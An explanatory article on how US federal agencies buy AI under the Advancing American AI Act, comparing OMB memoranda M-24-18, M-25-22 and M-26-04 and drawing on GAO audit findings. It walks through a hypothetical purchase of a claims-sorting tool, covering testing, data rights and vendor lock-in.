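# Buying and piloting AI in the US federal government under the Advancing American AI Act

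## What the Act requires of AI contracts, and OMB's two memoranda

The *Advancing American AI Act* (2022) is a United States federal law on how government agencies buy, catalogue and try out artificial intelligence. Congress passed it as sections 7221 to 7228 of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2023, and President Biden signed it on 23 December 2022. Most of its duties fall on the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda direct federal agencies. Section 7224 requires OMB to find a way to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy, rights and government data. Section 7225 covers public inventories of AI uses, and section 7226 covers four pilot projects. The Act exempts the intelligence agencies entirely. The Biden White House put federal purchases at over $750 billion a year, and purchases of IT products and services at more than $100 billion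 in 2023.

OMB has issued two memoranda to carry out the contracting duty. The first, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, also drew on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Based on the new order, OMB replaced M-24-18 with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22.

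Statutes, memoranda, regulations and contract clauses all bear on a federal AI purchase, but they bind different people. A statute binds whoever Congress names in it, and in section 7224(d) Congress named the Director of OMB, not contracting officers or vendors. An OMB memorandum instructs agency heads, and agencies must follow it, but a later director can withdraw it and a vendor who disregards it breaks no law. OMB wrote in a footnote to M-24-18 that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for contractors or the public". The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the standing rulebook for federal purchasing, has the force of law and supplies standard contract clauses. Changing it normally takes formal rulemaking. A contract clause binds the vendor because the vendor agreed to it. A protection that OMB demands of agencies therefore binds a vendor only when a contracting officer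 writes it into the solicitation (the document that invites offers) and then into the contract. Anyone checking a purchase has to read the contract as well as the memorandum.

In October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, issued a deviation from its acquisition regulation ahead of formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gave 19 October as the date the language would take effect. A class deviation of this sort is quicker than rulemaking and gives contracting officers clause text, which neither OMB memorandum provided.

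### Section 7224(d), item by item

Congress gave OMB one year to consult a working group from the interagency councils and develop an "initial means" of ensuring that contracts for AI systems and services do four things.

- They must align with the guidance on AI use that OMB issues under an earlier law, the AI in Government Act of 2020. That guidance was memorandum M-24-10 in 2024. Since April 2025 it has been OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, or M-25-21. The requirement therefore shifts whenever OMB rewrites its guidance on use, and a contracting memorandum built on M-24-10 could hardly have survived it.
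- They must address the protection of privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
- They must address the ownership and security of data that a contractor or subcontractor creates, uses, stores or disposes of on the government's behalf. Congress did not decide who should own the data, only that the contract must deal with the question.
- They must include "considerations for securing" the training data, algorithms and other components against misuse, unauthorised alteration, degradation or being put out of action. On this item alone OMB must consult the Secretaries of Homeland Security and Energy, the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Director of National Intelligence.

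A catch-all clause lets OMB add any other concern about appropriate use or the protection of government data. The subsection uses mild verbs ("align", "address", "include considerations") and leaves nearly all of the substance to OMB. OMB can therefore present two memoranda with very different contents as carrying out the same subsection.

Under the subsection, OMB "should" update the means continuously and "shall" do so within two years of enactment and at least every two years after that. The Director had to start briefing three congressional committees within 90 days, by 23 March 2023, then brief them every quarter until OMB first put the means into effect, and annually after that. The subsection expires on 23 December 2027. Congress attached no penalty to a missed deadline, so the briefings are the only check in the subsection itself.

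Section 7224(b) separately requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue departmental policies on acquiring and using AI, with the department's procurement, information, privacy and civil-rights chiefs taking part. The Secretary had 180 days, until 21 June 2023, to issue them. The policies must give full consideration to effects on privacy and rights, and to security against misuse. Buyers at the department therefore answer to its own policies as well as to OMB. The departmental duty has no end date, because the 2027 expiry covers only subsection (d).

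### Which rule governed which purchase

The initial means was due on 23 December 2023. OMB signed M-24-18 on 24 September 2024, nine months late, and released it on 3 October.

M-24-18 took effect in two stages. For "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, the two risk categories of the time, agencies had until 1 November 2024 to identify the contracts involved and until 1 December to bring them into compliance. For other AI, the memorandum applied only to solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, 180 days after signature, and to options that agencies exercised on old contracts after that date. OMB rescinded the memorandum on 3 April 2025, four months after the compliance deadline for the riskier uses but only eleven days after the rule for other AI took effect. Few federal purchases get from solicitation to award in eleven days, so that rule can have shaped hardly any new contracts.

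M-25-22 had the same 180-day delay. It applies to solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025 and to renewal or extension options that agencies exercise after that date.

| Solicitation issued | OMB's AI acquisition rule |
|---|---|
| Before 23 March 2025 | No general rule; M-24-18 for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, from 1 December 2024 to 3 April 2025 |
| 23 March to 2 April 2025 | M-24-18, lapsing on 3 April |
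| 3 April to 29 September 2025 | None for the individual purchase |
| From 30 September 2025 | M-25-22 |

For six months, an agency could invite offers for an AI system without any AI-specific acquisition rule from OMB applying to the resulting contract. The FAR and OMB's general policies on privacy and information security still applied, and M-25-21 governed the use of the AI on its own timetable. Clauses that agencies had already negotiated under M-24-18 still bound the vendors who had signed them, since rescinding a memorandum does not amend a contract. Section 7224(d) did not fill the gap, because its duty falls on OMB's Director. Agencies had 270 days, until 29 December 2025, to revise their internal procedures, so for the last three months of that period they had to apply M-25-22 to new solicitations under procedures that might still have predated it.

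### What OMB dropped, merged and added

M-24-18 is 36 pages long and M-25-22 is 13. They have much in common, including the test for which products count as AI systems and the expectation that agencies involve privacy officials early and form a team from several disciplines. Both also have terms on data, intellectual property and vendor lock-in.

The rules for existing contracts changed most abruptly. M-24-18 required agencies to review existing contracts for systems put to risky uses, including systems first bought for harmless ones, and to amend the terms where necessary. If an agency could not put the required safeguards in place and had no waiver, it had to stop using the system. M-25-22 requires no such review. It applies to an existing contract only when the agency exercises an option, so it may never apply to a long contract without options.

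OMB also merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact AI". M-25-21 defines this as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. OMB lists them in a footnote to M-25-22:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
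- access to critical government resources or services;
- human life and well-being;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information.

The footnote uses "the primary basis" where M-25-21 uses "a principal basis". The difference matters to a buyer whose system is one of several inputs to a decision. M-25-21's wider wording should prevail, because the footnote gives the term the meaning it has in that memorandum.

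OMB's later memorandum dropped several contract terms that had been in M-24-18. Under M-24-18, agencies buying AI for risky uses had to require vendors, as far as practicable, to disclose serious incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, or in a timely manner depending on severity. Each agency had to define what counted as serious. Where appropriate, vendors also had to share the results of tests for algorithmic discrimination, including the demographic make-up of the groups tested. For rights-impacting systems, contracts had to secure any vendor help the agency needed to notify people of adverse decisions and hear their appeals.

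Under M-24-18, agencies buying biometric identification systems were to seek verification that vendors had not trained them on unlawfully collected data, and to have facial recognition vendors submit their products to NIST's evaluations where practicable. The systems also had to have an adjustable minimum similarity score for candidate matches and keep detailed logs of use.

Further terms covered generative AI for general use across an agency. Vendors had to make realistic synthetic images, audio and video identifiable as AI output, for example by watermark. They also had to document how they had trained the model, work to filter out child sexual abuse material, and share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave). Agencies were also to consider the energy and water needed to train and run the system. None of these terms is in M-25-22, though OMB promised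 in that memo to write "playbooks" on biometrics and generative AI.

M-25-22 added a policy of buying American and maximising the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States", consistent with applicable law. OMB gave no test for whether a model is American and no price preference, so contracting officers have little to apply beyond a general instruction.

The newer memorandum, M-25-22, is broader than M-24-18 on testing rights but narrower on disclosure. M-24-18 required contracts to let agencies regularly test and monitor AI systems only when the AI was rights-impacting or safety-impacting. M-25-22 extends this requirement, where applicable, to contracts for AI systems and services generally. It also keeps the rule that agencies evaluate systems with data that they choose and that the vendor should not be able to see. M-24-18 barred contracts from preventing agencies from disclosing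 how they test and what they find, whereas M-25-22 protects only internal disclosure of the vendor's testing and its results.

### The reasons given, and the dispute over them

The Biden administration presented M-24-18 as a way to use the government's buying power to manage risk and keep the AI market competitive. The memorandum describes AI as a tremendous opportunity "provided that the risks presented by the use of AI technology are mitigated".

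The Trump administration defended the revised memoranda on grounds of speed and cost. In the White House's April 2025 announcement, Lynne Parker of the Office of Science and Technology Policy said they would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and support a competitive American market. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed a widening gap in federal AI adoption largely on bureaucracy and outdated procurement. A fact sheet that MeriTalk quoted recast agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy".

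The best argument against the change is that agencies need information only the vendor has. An agency can test a model on its own data, but it cannot easily learn that the same model failed badly for another customer last week, or how it performed across demographic groups in the vendor's own trials. M-25-21 still makes the agency responsible for managing high-impact AI, and without a contract term requiring the vendor to share such information, the agency may lack the facts to do it. Four months before the change, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs argued in its report *PREPARED for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) that without minimum standards for procurement, agencies can neither see into the systems they deploy nor judge whether they are suitable. The committee cited an algorithm that wrongly led to patients in severe pain being refused painkillers,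 a translation tool in an immigration court that contributed to the wrongful denial of an Afghan refugee's asylum claim, and a mortgage-approval algorithm whose scoring the responsible federal agency could not inspect. By the committee's account, only the immigration case involves a federal body using a tool itself, so the evidence supports the general worry better than it supports any particular clause. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also argues that guidance on risk assessment and on recourse for the people affected does a great deal to build trust in government AI.

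Defenders of M-25-22 can reply that it keeps the substance in a shorter form. Contracts must still ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum risk practices for high-impact uses, and agencies should still require enough information from vendors to complete an impact assessment. Many of the dropped terms were already qualified by "where appropriate" or "to the greatest extent practicable". Every additional clause also adds a burden, which is heavier for a small firm new to government work than for an established contractor.

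The defence seems right on testing, since the new memorandum requires more of it for all contracts. It is weaker on incidents, because M-25-22 doesn't require agencies to secure prompt notice of a serious failure, and an agency that wants such notice has to think of including it. M-24-18 can have done little to support the claim that bureaucracy was holding adoption back, because its general rule had been in effect for only eleven days when M-25-22 replaced it.

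### Has OMB updated M-25-22, and must it?

OMB had not revised M-25-22 by early July 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda at that time had fifteen entries in the 2026 series, none of which replaced M-25-22. The OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), a policy-database entry dated 3 July, also treats M-25-22 as the successor to M-24-18.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, "complements" M-25-22 and applies to large language models. It implements Executive Order 14319, which requires models that the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Every solicitation or order for a language model after 11 December 2025 must include contract terms requiring this. It must also request an acceptable use policy, summary documentation on the model, system or data, resources for users and a channel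 for their complaints. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum partly restores what OMB had removed eight months earlier, since agencies may again ask vendors for red-teaming information and the results of bias evaluations. The concern is now political slant, rather than the discrimination between demographic groups that M-24-18 addressed.

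The Act does not make entirely clear when each two-year update is due. The first was due by 23 December 2024. OMB called M-24-18 the initial means, so it cannot count as an update. The first update was therefore M-25-22, which came just over three months late. The next is due on 23 December 2026 if the two-year periods run from the date in the statute, or on 3 April 2027 if they run from the last actual update. The earlier date fits the text slightly better, because "thereafter" directly follows the fixed two-year deadline. M-26-04 probably does not count as an update, because OMB issued it to implement an executive order and did not invoke the Act. If it did count, the next update would be due in December 2027.

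The answer makes little practical difference to a buyer. M-25-22 stays in force even if OMB misses an update. It will probably also remain in force after section 7224(d) expires in December 2027, because it has no end date and rests on executive orders as well as on the Act. M-26-04, however, lapses on 11 December 2027, two years after issue, unless OMB extends it.

### The bill that would have gone further

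On 11 June 2024, Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced S. 4495, a bill that would have given AI contract terms a firmer legal basis. The U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024), as the committee reported it, would have given the council that writes the FAR 15 months to review the regulation and update it as needed for AI. Starting a year after enactment, agencies could have obtained AI for a high-risk use only if the contract included certain terms, including notice of any adverse outcome with an explanation of its cause, isolation of non-public government data from other data, and continuing tests.

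The committee softened the bill. The original gave an agency the right to suspend a system whose risks became unacceptable, while under the substitute the agency "may consider" suspension. The substitute's procurement section also omits the original's sentence that the new law would override any conflicting OMB guidance under section 7224(d). Even so, every Republican present opposed the bill, which the committee approved by 8 votes to 3 on 31 July 2024.

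Peters reported the bill to the full Senate on 16 December 2024. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *PREPARED for AI Act*, lists its placement on the Senate calendar that day as the last action, and the bill expired when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Had it passed, a new administration would have needed rulemaking to remove the terms from the FAR and an act of Congress to lift the underlying requirement. Because it did not pass, one new memorandum was enough to remove the terms.

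## Planning and running an AI purchase under M-25-22

The longest part of M-25-22 follows the order of a purchase, from the first statement of need to closeout. Each step mixes duties ("must") with advice ("should" or "encouraged"), and many of the duties apply only as far as practicable. OMB doesn't ask agencies to record why a step was impracticable, but a buyer who skips one should write down the reason, because a reviewer otherwise can't tell a deliberate decision from an oversight.

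The steps below use an invented example. A benefits agency receives more disability claims than its examiners can read promptly. It wants a tool that reads each new claim and sends it to one of three queues: ready for a decision, missing evidence, or needing a specialist.

The fullest evidence on how such purchases go wrong is in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at GSA. It read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed officials at those agencies and at the Department of Commerce. GAO picked the 13 acquisitions for variety, so the results do not generalise to all federal purchases. All the contracts predate M-25-22, so the audit can't show whether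 the memorandum works.

### Does the memorandum cover the purchase?

The Act's definition of an AI system excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". Under the heading "Covered AI", OMB says agencies should ask whether such a product is widely available to the public or was specialised or customised for the agency, and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI or is mainly an AI product. The exclusion applies only if the product is widely available and has substantial purposes other than AI.

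In OMB's example, ordinary word-processing software that corrects spelling and suggests text is probably exempt, but software that an agency uses primarily for its AI functions is probably covered. Coverage therefore depends on how the agency uses a product as well as on the product itself. The claims tool is plainly covered, since it is customised and has only AI functions. The answer would be less clear if the agency switched on a new AI sorting feature in commercial case-management software it already had. The software is mostly not AI, but the agency would be adopting the feature for its AI, so the safer course is to treat it as covered.

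Agencies overlook this second kind of purchase. GSA, for instance, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that the agency hadn't requested. If an AI feature arrives with an upgrade and the file doesn't answer OMB's two questions, probably nobody asked them.

The memorandum also does not apply to:

- national security systems and the intelligence agencies;
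- AI for basic, applied or experimental research, unless the research aims to develop a particular application within the agency;
- AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by its own choice.

If the benefits agency hired a firm to scan paper claims and the firm chose to use AI for the job, the last of these exclusions would apply. The agency would still have to decide whether the solicitation should require vendors to disclose such use.

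GSA's October 2026 contract clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, as Will reported, so a word processor exempt from M-25-22 may still fall under the clause when an agency buys it on GSA's terms. The clause excludes a contractor's internal AI unless the government receives or has access to it, or the contracting officer specifies otherwise.

### The team and the first judgement on impact

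Agencies must have a procedure for convening a cross-functional team and, under "Identification of Requirements", should follow it for each purchase. OMB suggests including experts in acquisition, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, budgeting, data, law and program evaluation, in proportion to the complexity and risk of the purchase. The team must identify risks to the nine principles for government AI in Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in 2020. Because the claims tool will handle personal information, the agency's senior privacy official must also take part before the solicitation goes out.

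Technical experts are the team members most often missing. The closest real counterpart to the example is VA's Automated Decision Support, which helps assess veterans' benefit claims. Its officials told GAO that they struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. A team has the same problem if it sets a criterion such as "advanced AI capability" that none of its members know how to score.

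Agencies must then identify the reasonably foreseeable uses of the system and, as far as practicable, judge whether any is likely to be high-impact. For example, a tool that only sorts claims could delay a claim for months by putting it in the wrong queue, and busy examiners may come to treat the tool's label as a recommendation. Both effects are foreseeable, so an agency buying such a tool should plan for a high-impact system. It should be wary of a "not high-impact" finding based only on the fact that a human makes the final decision, since AI output can still be a principal basis for that decision.

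### Market research and the choice of contract

Everything under "Broad Market Research" and "Product Demonstration" is advice. Agencies should research the market thoroughly, draw on what other agencies know and, when appropriate, look for firms new to government work. Where practicable, they should seek demonstrations under conditions close to real use, including network conditions like their own. For the claims tool, that means using poor scans and handwritten forms, because a demonstration on the vendor's tidy sample files is of little use to the agency.

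The agency also has to choose between a new contract and an order under an existing one. Senior VA officials told GAO that a new contract under the FAR can take two years to award. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) avoided such a delay by using an existing contract to buy a generative AI tool to help communities write disaster plans, but as a result it could not require the vendor to test the tool after award. More buyers will face this problem because revised FAR text now requires agencies to use certain government-wide contracts unless an exception applies. Before ordering, they need to check that the existing terms allow the testing that M-25-22 requires.

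GSA's *Buy SI*, a web page for federal buyers, lists the main government-wide offers. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, though M-25-22 still uses "AI". *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department's instructions on the change preserve legal language.

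In late November 2026, Google's offer cost $0.47 per agency until February 2027, and xAI's cost $0.42 until March 2027. Anthropic offered 40% off the price of tokens, the units of text by which both it and OpenAI bill, until January 2029, and OpenAI offered 50% off until December 2028. A buyer can't infer the cost of full use a year later from a 47-cent trial, so it needs the later price in writing before building a process around the product.

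### Paying for results

OMB strongly encourages performance-based buying, in which the contract specifies the results and leaves the method to the vendor. A traditional statement of work prescribes tasks. A statement of objectives gives only the agency's goals and lets vendors propose how to meet them, while a performance work statement sets out the required results in measurable terms. A quality assurance surveillance plan describes how the government will check those results. The agency may negotiate this plan with the vendor, which helps when the agency can't decide on the right measures in advance.

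For the claims tool, the objective might be to get each claim to the right examiner within a day. Under the surveillance plan, experienced examiners could re-sort a random sample of claims every month and compare their choices with the tool's.

Contract incentives are optional, but an agency that considers them must think carefully about whether the measures match the outcomes it wants. For example, a bonus for average speed would reward a vendor whose tool processed easy claims quickly but left hard ones waiting.

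Maven, a Defense Department program that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, began without well-defined requirements because the department wanted the capability quickly. Officials told GAO that they then could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables and were adding performance measures to the follow-on contracts. An agency risks the same problem if its draft contract lists deliverables but doesn't define what results would count as failure.

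### What the solicitation must disclose

When practicable, agencies must disclose in the solicitation whether the planned use is high-impact, or reasonably likely to become so during the contract. If the use may be high-impact, they must also tell vendors what transparency and documentation they will require. The benefits agency would state that it expects a high-impact use and list the information it needs for its impact assessment. Vendors can then include the work of providing that information in their price. If the agency asks only after award, it may have to pay extra for the documents or do without them.

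Reliance on old boilerplate is another weakness. VA officials said their department's standard security language did not adequately protect veterans' information in the claims system, so they had to work on more comprehensive terms.

### Testing before award

Under "Testing and Evaluation", agencies must test proposed systems to the greatest extent practicable. GAO's summary of the memorandum understates this requirement by saying agencies are "encouraged" to do so. Agencies should also consider building a test environment on their own networks and check again for new risks before choosing a vendor.

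The benefits agency could set aside several thousand closed claims that its examiners have already sorted, and run every vendor's tool on them. It should score each type of claim separately. Suppose that 5% of claims involve rare conditions, and that a tool sorts 97% of ordinary claims correctly but only 60% of the rare ones. Its overall score would still be about 95%, so it would meet a single pass mark of 90% despite its poor results on rare conditions.

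Officials found that FEMA's tool for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. FEMA did not document these findings, and it kept the vendor for another 12 months. It had retired the tool by February 2026.

Some agencies test AI products as part of the buying process. Maven officials gave several vendors small contracts before committing to larger ones. GSA ran reliability tests on several products before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, its platform that gives agencies access to various AI models. Officials at NIST told the auditors that no well-defined universal tests exist, so each agency has to design its own to suit the job.

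### Testing and version control during the contract

Passing a test before award is weak evidence of how the system will perform a year later, because the vendor may have changed the model and the claims may have changed too. OMB sets firm terms on the agency's right to keep testing but much weaker ones on control over new versions. The "must" terms below apply to AI contracts "where applicable", and the third column gives possible wording for the invented tool.

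| Contract term | Strength in M-25-22 | For the claims tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agency can test and monitor regularly | Must | Quarterly tests, scored by claim type |
| Vendor allows the access and time for independent tests | Must | Ten working days per test at no extra charge |
| Contract details the vendor's own testing procedures | Must | A schedule of tests and the data behind them |
| Vendor monitors performance and corrects faults | Encouraged | Monthly error report, with a deadline for corrections |
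| New versions meet performance standards before release, or vendor rolls back | Encouraged | Agency test before release; old version kept for 90 days |
| Notice before new AI features | Should consider, where relevant | 30 days' notice, with the feature off until approved |

Agencies must use their own data for independent tests, and the data should resemble what the system handles in real use. A vendor that has the test data could tune the tool to the test, but the data is hard to withhold when the tool runs on the vendor's servers, because running the test sends the data there. The agency can test on its own network, forbid the vendor to keep the inputs, or draw a fresh sample for each test. An agency may instead let the vendor do the testing, but it must then monitor the work closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

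The encouraged terms belong in almost any contract for a hosted model. Without them, a vendor could replace the version that passed the agency's tests with one the agency has never seen. Roll-back works only if the vendor is still running the old version. A sudden change in the share of claims going to each queue, with no release notice to explain it, suggests that the vendor has changed something.

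GSA's clause fills part of the gap. Will reported that contractors must tell the government within seven days of changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards or degrade performance, and that the government may suspend use of a language model at any time. But a seven-day notice may come after the change, whereas OMB recommends notice beforehand. The clause also might not cover a change that the vendor regards as an improvement, even if it makes the model worse at sorting rare claims.

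### Authorization, value and the decision to stop

Before deployment, an AI system that runs as a federal information system must have an authorization to operate, which is an agency official's formal acceptance of its security risks. GSA advises buyers to build on another agency's authorization where one exists. It also requires cloud vendors to have, or be in the process of getting, approval from FedRAMP, the government's security review program for cloud services. The benefits agency's own official still has to authorize the claims tool before it processes real claims, even in a trial.

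Once the system is running, agencies must oversee it in line with the contract and watch for new risks to privacy and civil rights. As far as practicable, they should also review its value periodically, considering its risks, its running costs and how effective it is compared with alternatives. For the claims tool, a fair review would compare it with the old way of sorting and include in its costs the hours examiners spend moving misplaced claims.

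Agencies often misjudge what AI will cost. Officials at Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that buyers tend to count the cost of training a model but forget the cost of the computing needed to run it. The Army rejected one proposal for targeting software in combat vehicles that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. GSA chose to pay for USAi by usage instead of by licence because it expected most employees to use it lightly. The claims tool would be in constant use, so usage pricing could easily cost more than licences.

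Where practicable, agencies should also set criteria for ending use. The benefits agency might decide in advance to stop if examiners move more than one claim in ten to another queue for two consecutive quarters. In January 2023, VA retired SoKAT, a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, after officials concluded that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. It never entered production. A renewal request that gives the number of users but not what the tool has improved suggests that nobody has set such criteria.

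### Learning from other agencies' purchases

VA recorded no lessons from SoKAT, although it had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined systematically collected lessons or had a policy requiring them to. Officials said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI and would welcome contract terms that other agencies had already vetted.

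The auditors also grouped officials' complaints into six areas:

- access to technical experts;
- rights over data and intellectual property;
- slow acquisition methods;
- unclear requirements and contract terms;
- testing;
- cost.

Officials at all five agencies interviewed raised every one of these problems. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the auditors started with problems that most of the agencies had mentioned and then checked them with the rest.

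GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require staff to collect lessons and send them to a shared repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. GAO's web page for the audit lists all four recommendations as open.

OMB had given GSA 200 days, until 20 October 2025, to develop the repository, which is to hold tools, sample clauses and negotiated prices. Only executive-branch agencies can use it, so vendors and the public can't see which clauses agencies are sharing. OMB also gave GSA 100 days to plan public buying guides, but set no date for publishing them. An earlier guide, GSA's *Generative AI and Specialized Computing Infrastructure Acquisition Resource Guide*, explains the basic terms to civilian buyers and urges them to work with technical experts. GSA's current web page is much shorter and gives contracting officers no clauses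 to use. It sensibly advises buyers to start from the agency's need, test with a small group, protect data, involve the key officials and cap usage costs.

GSA was slow to update its own procedures. It promised in its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* to issue a new directive covering AI procurement by 29 December 2025, OMB's deadline for revised procedures, but signed the directive ten weeks later, on 11 March 2026 (GSA, 2026). The directive applies to AI that GSA buys, except common commercial products with embedded AI "not primarily used for AI purposes". That wording puts more emphasis on how the agency actually uses a product than OMB's two questions do.

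### How much agencies spend

Federal spending on AI contracts is rising fast, though estimates vary with the method. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* found 1,743 contracts with "AI" in their descriptions in 2026. Obligations, the money agencies have legally committed, rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026, according to Dawson, Denford and Desouza's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. The contracts' potential value, which assumes agencies use them in full, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion.

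*From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports 472 contracts at 17 agencies in 2022, 961 at 23 agencies in 2024, and 28 agencies with contracts in 2026. It puts 2024 obligations at $355 million, which must be an error, since only the $675 million figure fits the 966% growth it reports.

A search for "AI" in descriptions misses contracts that use other words and includes some in which AI is a minor part. Other counts are hard to reconcile with one based on such a search. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* put obligations on prime contracts at $5.6 billion over those three years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives about $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024, but includes grants. Growth within one series is more reliable than any comparison between series.

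The Defense Department held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts in 2026 and 98.9% of their potential value. The other 424 contracts had a potential value of about $1.1 billion. M-25-22 exempts national security systems, so much of the defense money may fall outside it. The memorandum may therefore govern far less than the total federal spending on AI.

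## Contract terms on data, intellectual property and vendor lock-in

An agency that buys AI gives the vendor data as well as money, and it may not own much of what it gets back. Congress left ownership open in section 7224(d), and OMB did the same in M-25-22. Agencies must include terms that "clearly delineate" each side's rights, so every contract has to settle ownership item by item. For the hypothetical claims-sorting tool, a sensible division would look like this:

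| Item | In the claims tool | What the contract should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Claims and medical records | Agency owns them; vendor uses them only to run the tool |
| Prompts | Written instructions on how to sort | Agency owns them and can export them as text |
| Outputs | The queue chosen for each claim, with reasons | Agency owns them; vendor trains no other model on them |
| Base model | The general model underneath | Vendor owns it; agency has a licence |
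| Fine-tuned weights | Changes made by training on past claims | Open to negotiation: ownership, exclusive use or deletion |
| Code | Links to the case-management system | Agency can reuse what the vendor wrote under the contract |
| Documentation | Set-up instructions and test results | Agency can pass it to the next vendor |

The weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, are the hardest item. Fine-tuning adjusts them by training an existing model on new examples. The result combines the vendor's model with patterns from the agency's data, so both sides have a fair claim to it. But owning the adjusted weights may be worth little if they work only with a base model that the vendor keeps. The benefits agency would do better to insist on the training examples, with its examiners' labels, in a form that another vendor could use. It should also require the vendor to delete the weights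 or reserve them for the agency, since a model can sometimes reproduce records from its training data.

### OMB's rules on data and licences

M-25-22 requires each agency to revisit its process for handling data ownership and intellectual property, and contracts must then follow that process. Agencies had 200 days, until 20 October 2025, to put the process into their policies. OMB presents its detailed rules as matters that the process "should address", so even the strictest rules apply to contracts through the agency's own policy, which a reviewer also needs to read.

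The first rule is that the licence should fit the intended use. A licence for the claims tool should cover every office that will sort claims and any contractor who helps. Otherwise, the agency will have to ask the vendor for more rights once it depends on the tool.

The agency should also keep access to the components it needs to run and monitor the system for as long as necessary. This is difficult with a hosted model because the vendor can retire it, and knowing the retirement date is of limited use if the agency can't try the replacement first. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the approach in GSA's new AI clause, which combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests by the buyer.

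Vendors may collect and keep agency information only when "reasonably necessary" for the purposes of the contract. Because the parties may disagree about what that phrase allows, the contract should state how long vendors can keep the information. The benefits agency might allow 30 days for investigating faults and then require the vendor to delete the information, including from backups.

The strictest rule is that contracts should permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public agency inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The ban continues after the contract ends. Including outputs matters because a vendor could otherwise train a new model to imitate the tool's decisions without using the original inputs.

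The wording still doesn't clearly cover a model that the vendor uses only internally, or staff reading claims to improve a product. It also doesn't specify who in the agency can consent. A careful buyer would ban all use beyond performing the contract and name the official whose written consent counts, so that nobody can consent by clicking through a settings page.

### Making it possible to leave

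Lock-in protection is compulsory in principle but flexible in content. Where applicable, contracts must include terms to reduce the risk that changing vendors becomes too expensive. OMB lists the main options:

- **Knowledge transfer.** The outgoing vendor explains the system to the agency or its successor. For the claims tool, this would include known faults and the reasons for past changes to the prompts.
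- **Portability.** The agency can move data and models without costly conversion or a second storage system.
- **Rights to code and models produced under the contract.** Without them, the agency may pay a second vendor to rebuild what it has already bought.
- **Clear licensing and pricing.** The agency knows the price of renewal, extra users and extra volume before it commits.

OMB also suggests that agencies comparing offers favour well-defined programming interfaces, good development records and open-source licences. It suggests favouring vendors that avoid minimum spends, tied products, bulk pricing and exclusive discounts that push an agency towards a single supplier.

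At closeout, as soon as the agency decides not to extend the contract, it should work with the vendor on the format and usability of the data, any date on which access expires, and a plan for transfers. If the contract doesn't already cover these, the agency has to negotiate them with a vendor that has just lost the agency's business. The benefits agency should ask for a trial export within the first few months, while the vendor still wants the agency to exercise the next option, and have someone outside the vendor's team try to use the files.

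OMB's M-24-18 was more specific than M-25-22 about egress fees (what cloud companies charge customers for moving data out), price sharing between agencies, and the disclosure of copyrighted training material. M-25-22 mentions neither egress fees nor copyright. It still allows price sharing, since agencies may put negotiated costs in GSA's repository. The omission of egress fees probably matters most to buyers, because a vendor can let an agency export all its data and still charge heavily for every gigabyte.

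### How a cheap first year leads to lock-in

Suppose Vendor A charges $0.2 million in the first year and $3 million in each of the next two, while Vendor B charges $2 million every year. After a year with A, staying would cost another $6 million. Moving to B would cost $4 million, plus the cost of converting data, rebuilding links to other systems, retraining staff and authorizing the new system.

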